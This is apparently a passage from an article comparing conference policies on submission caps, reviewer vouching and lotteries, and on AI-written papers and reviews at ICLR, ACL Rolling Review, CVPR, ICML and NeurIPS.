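The only result so far is the unofficial count of about 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027 that Hiemstra posted in October. There might have been more without the caps, since some authors must have held papers back. But a limit per author can't control the total when the number of authors is growing, which is probably the main weakness of ICLR's approach.

ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for several language-processing conferences, set out new rules in its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). In May 2026 it received about 17,000 submissions, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Most of those authors had submitted only one paper, so a cap of one paper per newcomer would not have affected them. The service therefore refused requests to give every newcomer one free submission.

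Its solution is to limit reviewing to the number of reviewers available. From October 2026, each submission must name a qualified person who will review or serve as a chair. This person need not be an author, but must vouch that the paper is ready for a top conference. One person can support at most two submissions and may have to write up to ten reviews in return, so unlike at ICLR, lending a name to a paper can mean a lot of work. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity, and the organisers may reject those not selected unread. Each author can submit at most 20 papers, with at most five as first author.

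The lottery puts a firm limit on reviewers' workload, which ICLR's caps don't. But a newcomer's paper, however good, may get no review if the author knows nobody who will vouch for it. To compensate, the service has broadened the qualifications for reviewers and proposes to match newcomers with mentors. The first deadline under the new rules was 12 October 2026, and the service was still working out the details when it announced the rules.

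Other venues use similar limits. CVPR 2027 keeps its 2026 limit of 25 papers per author and adds the same one-paper rule for newcomers as ICLR. TMLR has annual quotas. A submission fee would also discourage extra papers by charging for each one, but it would burden authors with little funding the most.

### How the responses compare

| Response | What it targets | How people can evade it | Whom it burdens |
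|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (ICLR, CVPR, FAccT) | Hidden AI use and unchecked output | Saying nothing, or admitting only to polishing | Honest users, if reviewers mark them down |
| Ban with marked PDFs (ICML 2026) | Reviewers who paste an LLM's review | Removing the hidden text or rewording the output | Co-authors of the people caught, and area chairs |
| Detector thresholds (NeurIPS position papers) | Papers mostly written by an LLM | Paraphrasing tools, or rewriting enough by hand | Careful authors who use AI heavily |
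| Caps per author (ICLR, CVPR) | People who submit many papers | Gift authorship | Newcomers with several good papers |
| A reviewer for each paper (ACL Rolling Review) | The shortage of reviewers | Naming someone who reviews carelessly | Newcomers without contacts |
| Naming authors (ICLR) | Careless submissions | None after the deadline, but authors may not care | Authors whose early work is weak |

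The measures with the clearest evidence, such as marked PDFs and checks for invented references, are also the narrowest. They catch people who submit AI output without checking it. An author or reviewer who spends ten minutes tidying up the output will usually escape both.

The measures can also work against each other. Reviewers at ICML who admitted to inappropriate LLM use mostly blamed too many papers and too little time. Compulsory reviewing adds people who may not want to do the work and so have the most reason to give it to a chatbot. Smaller workloads would remove part of the motive, but so far only the lottery at ACL Rolling Review guarantees them.
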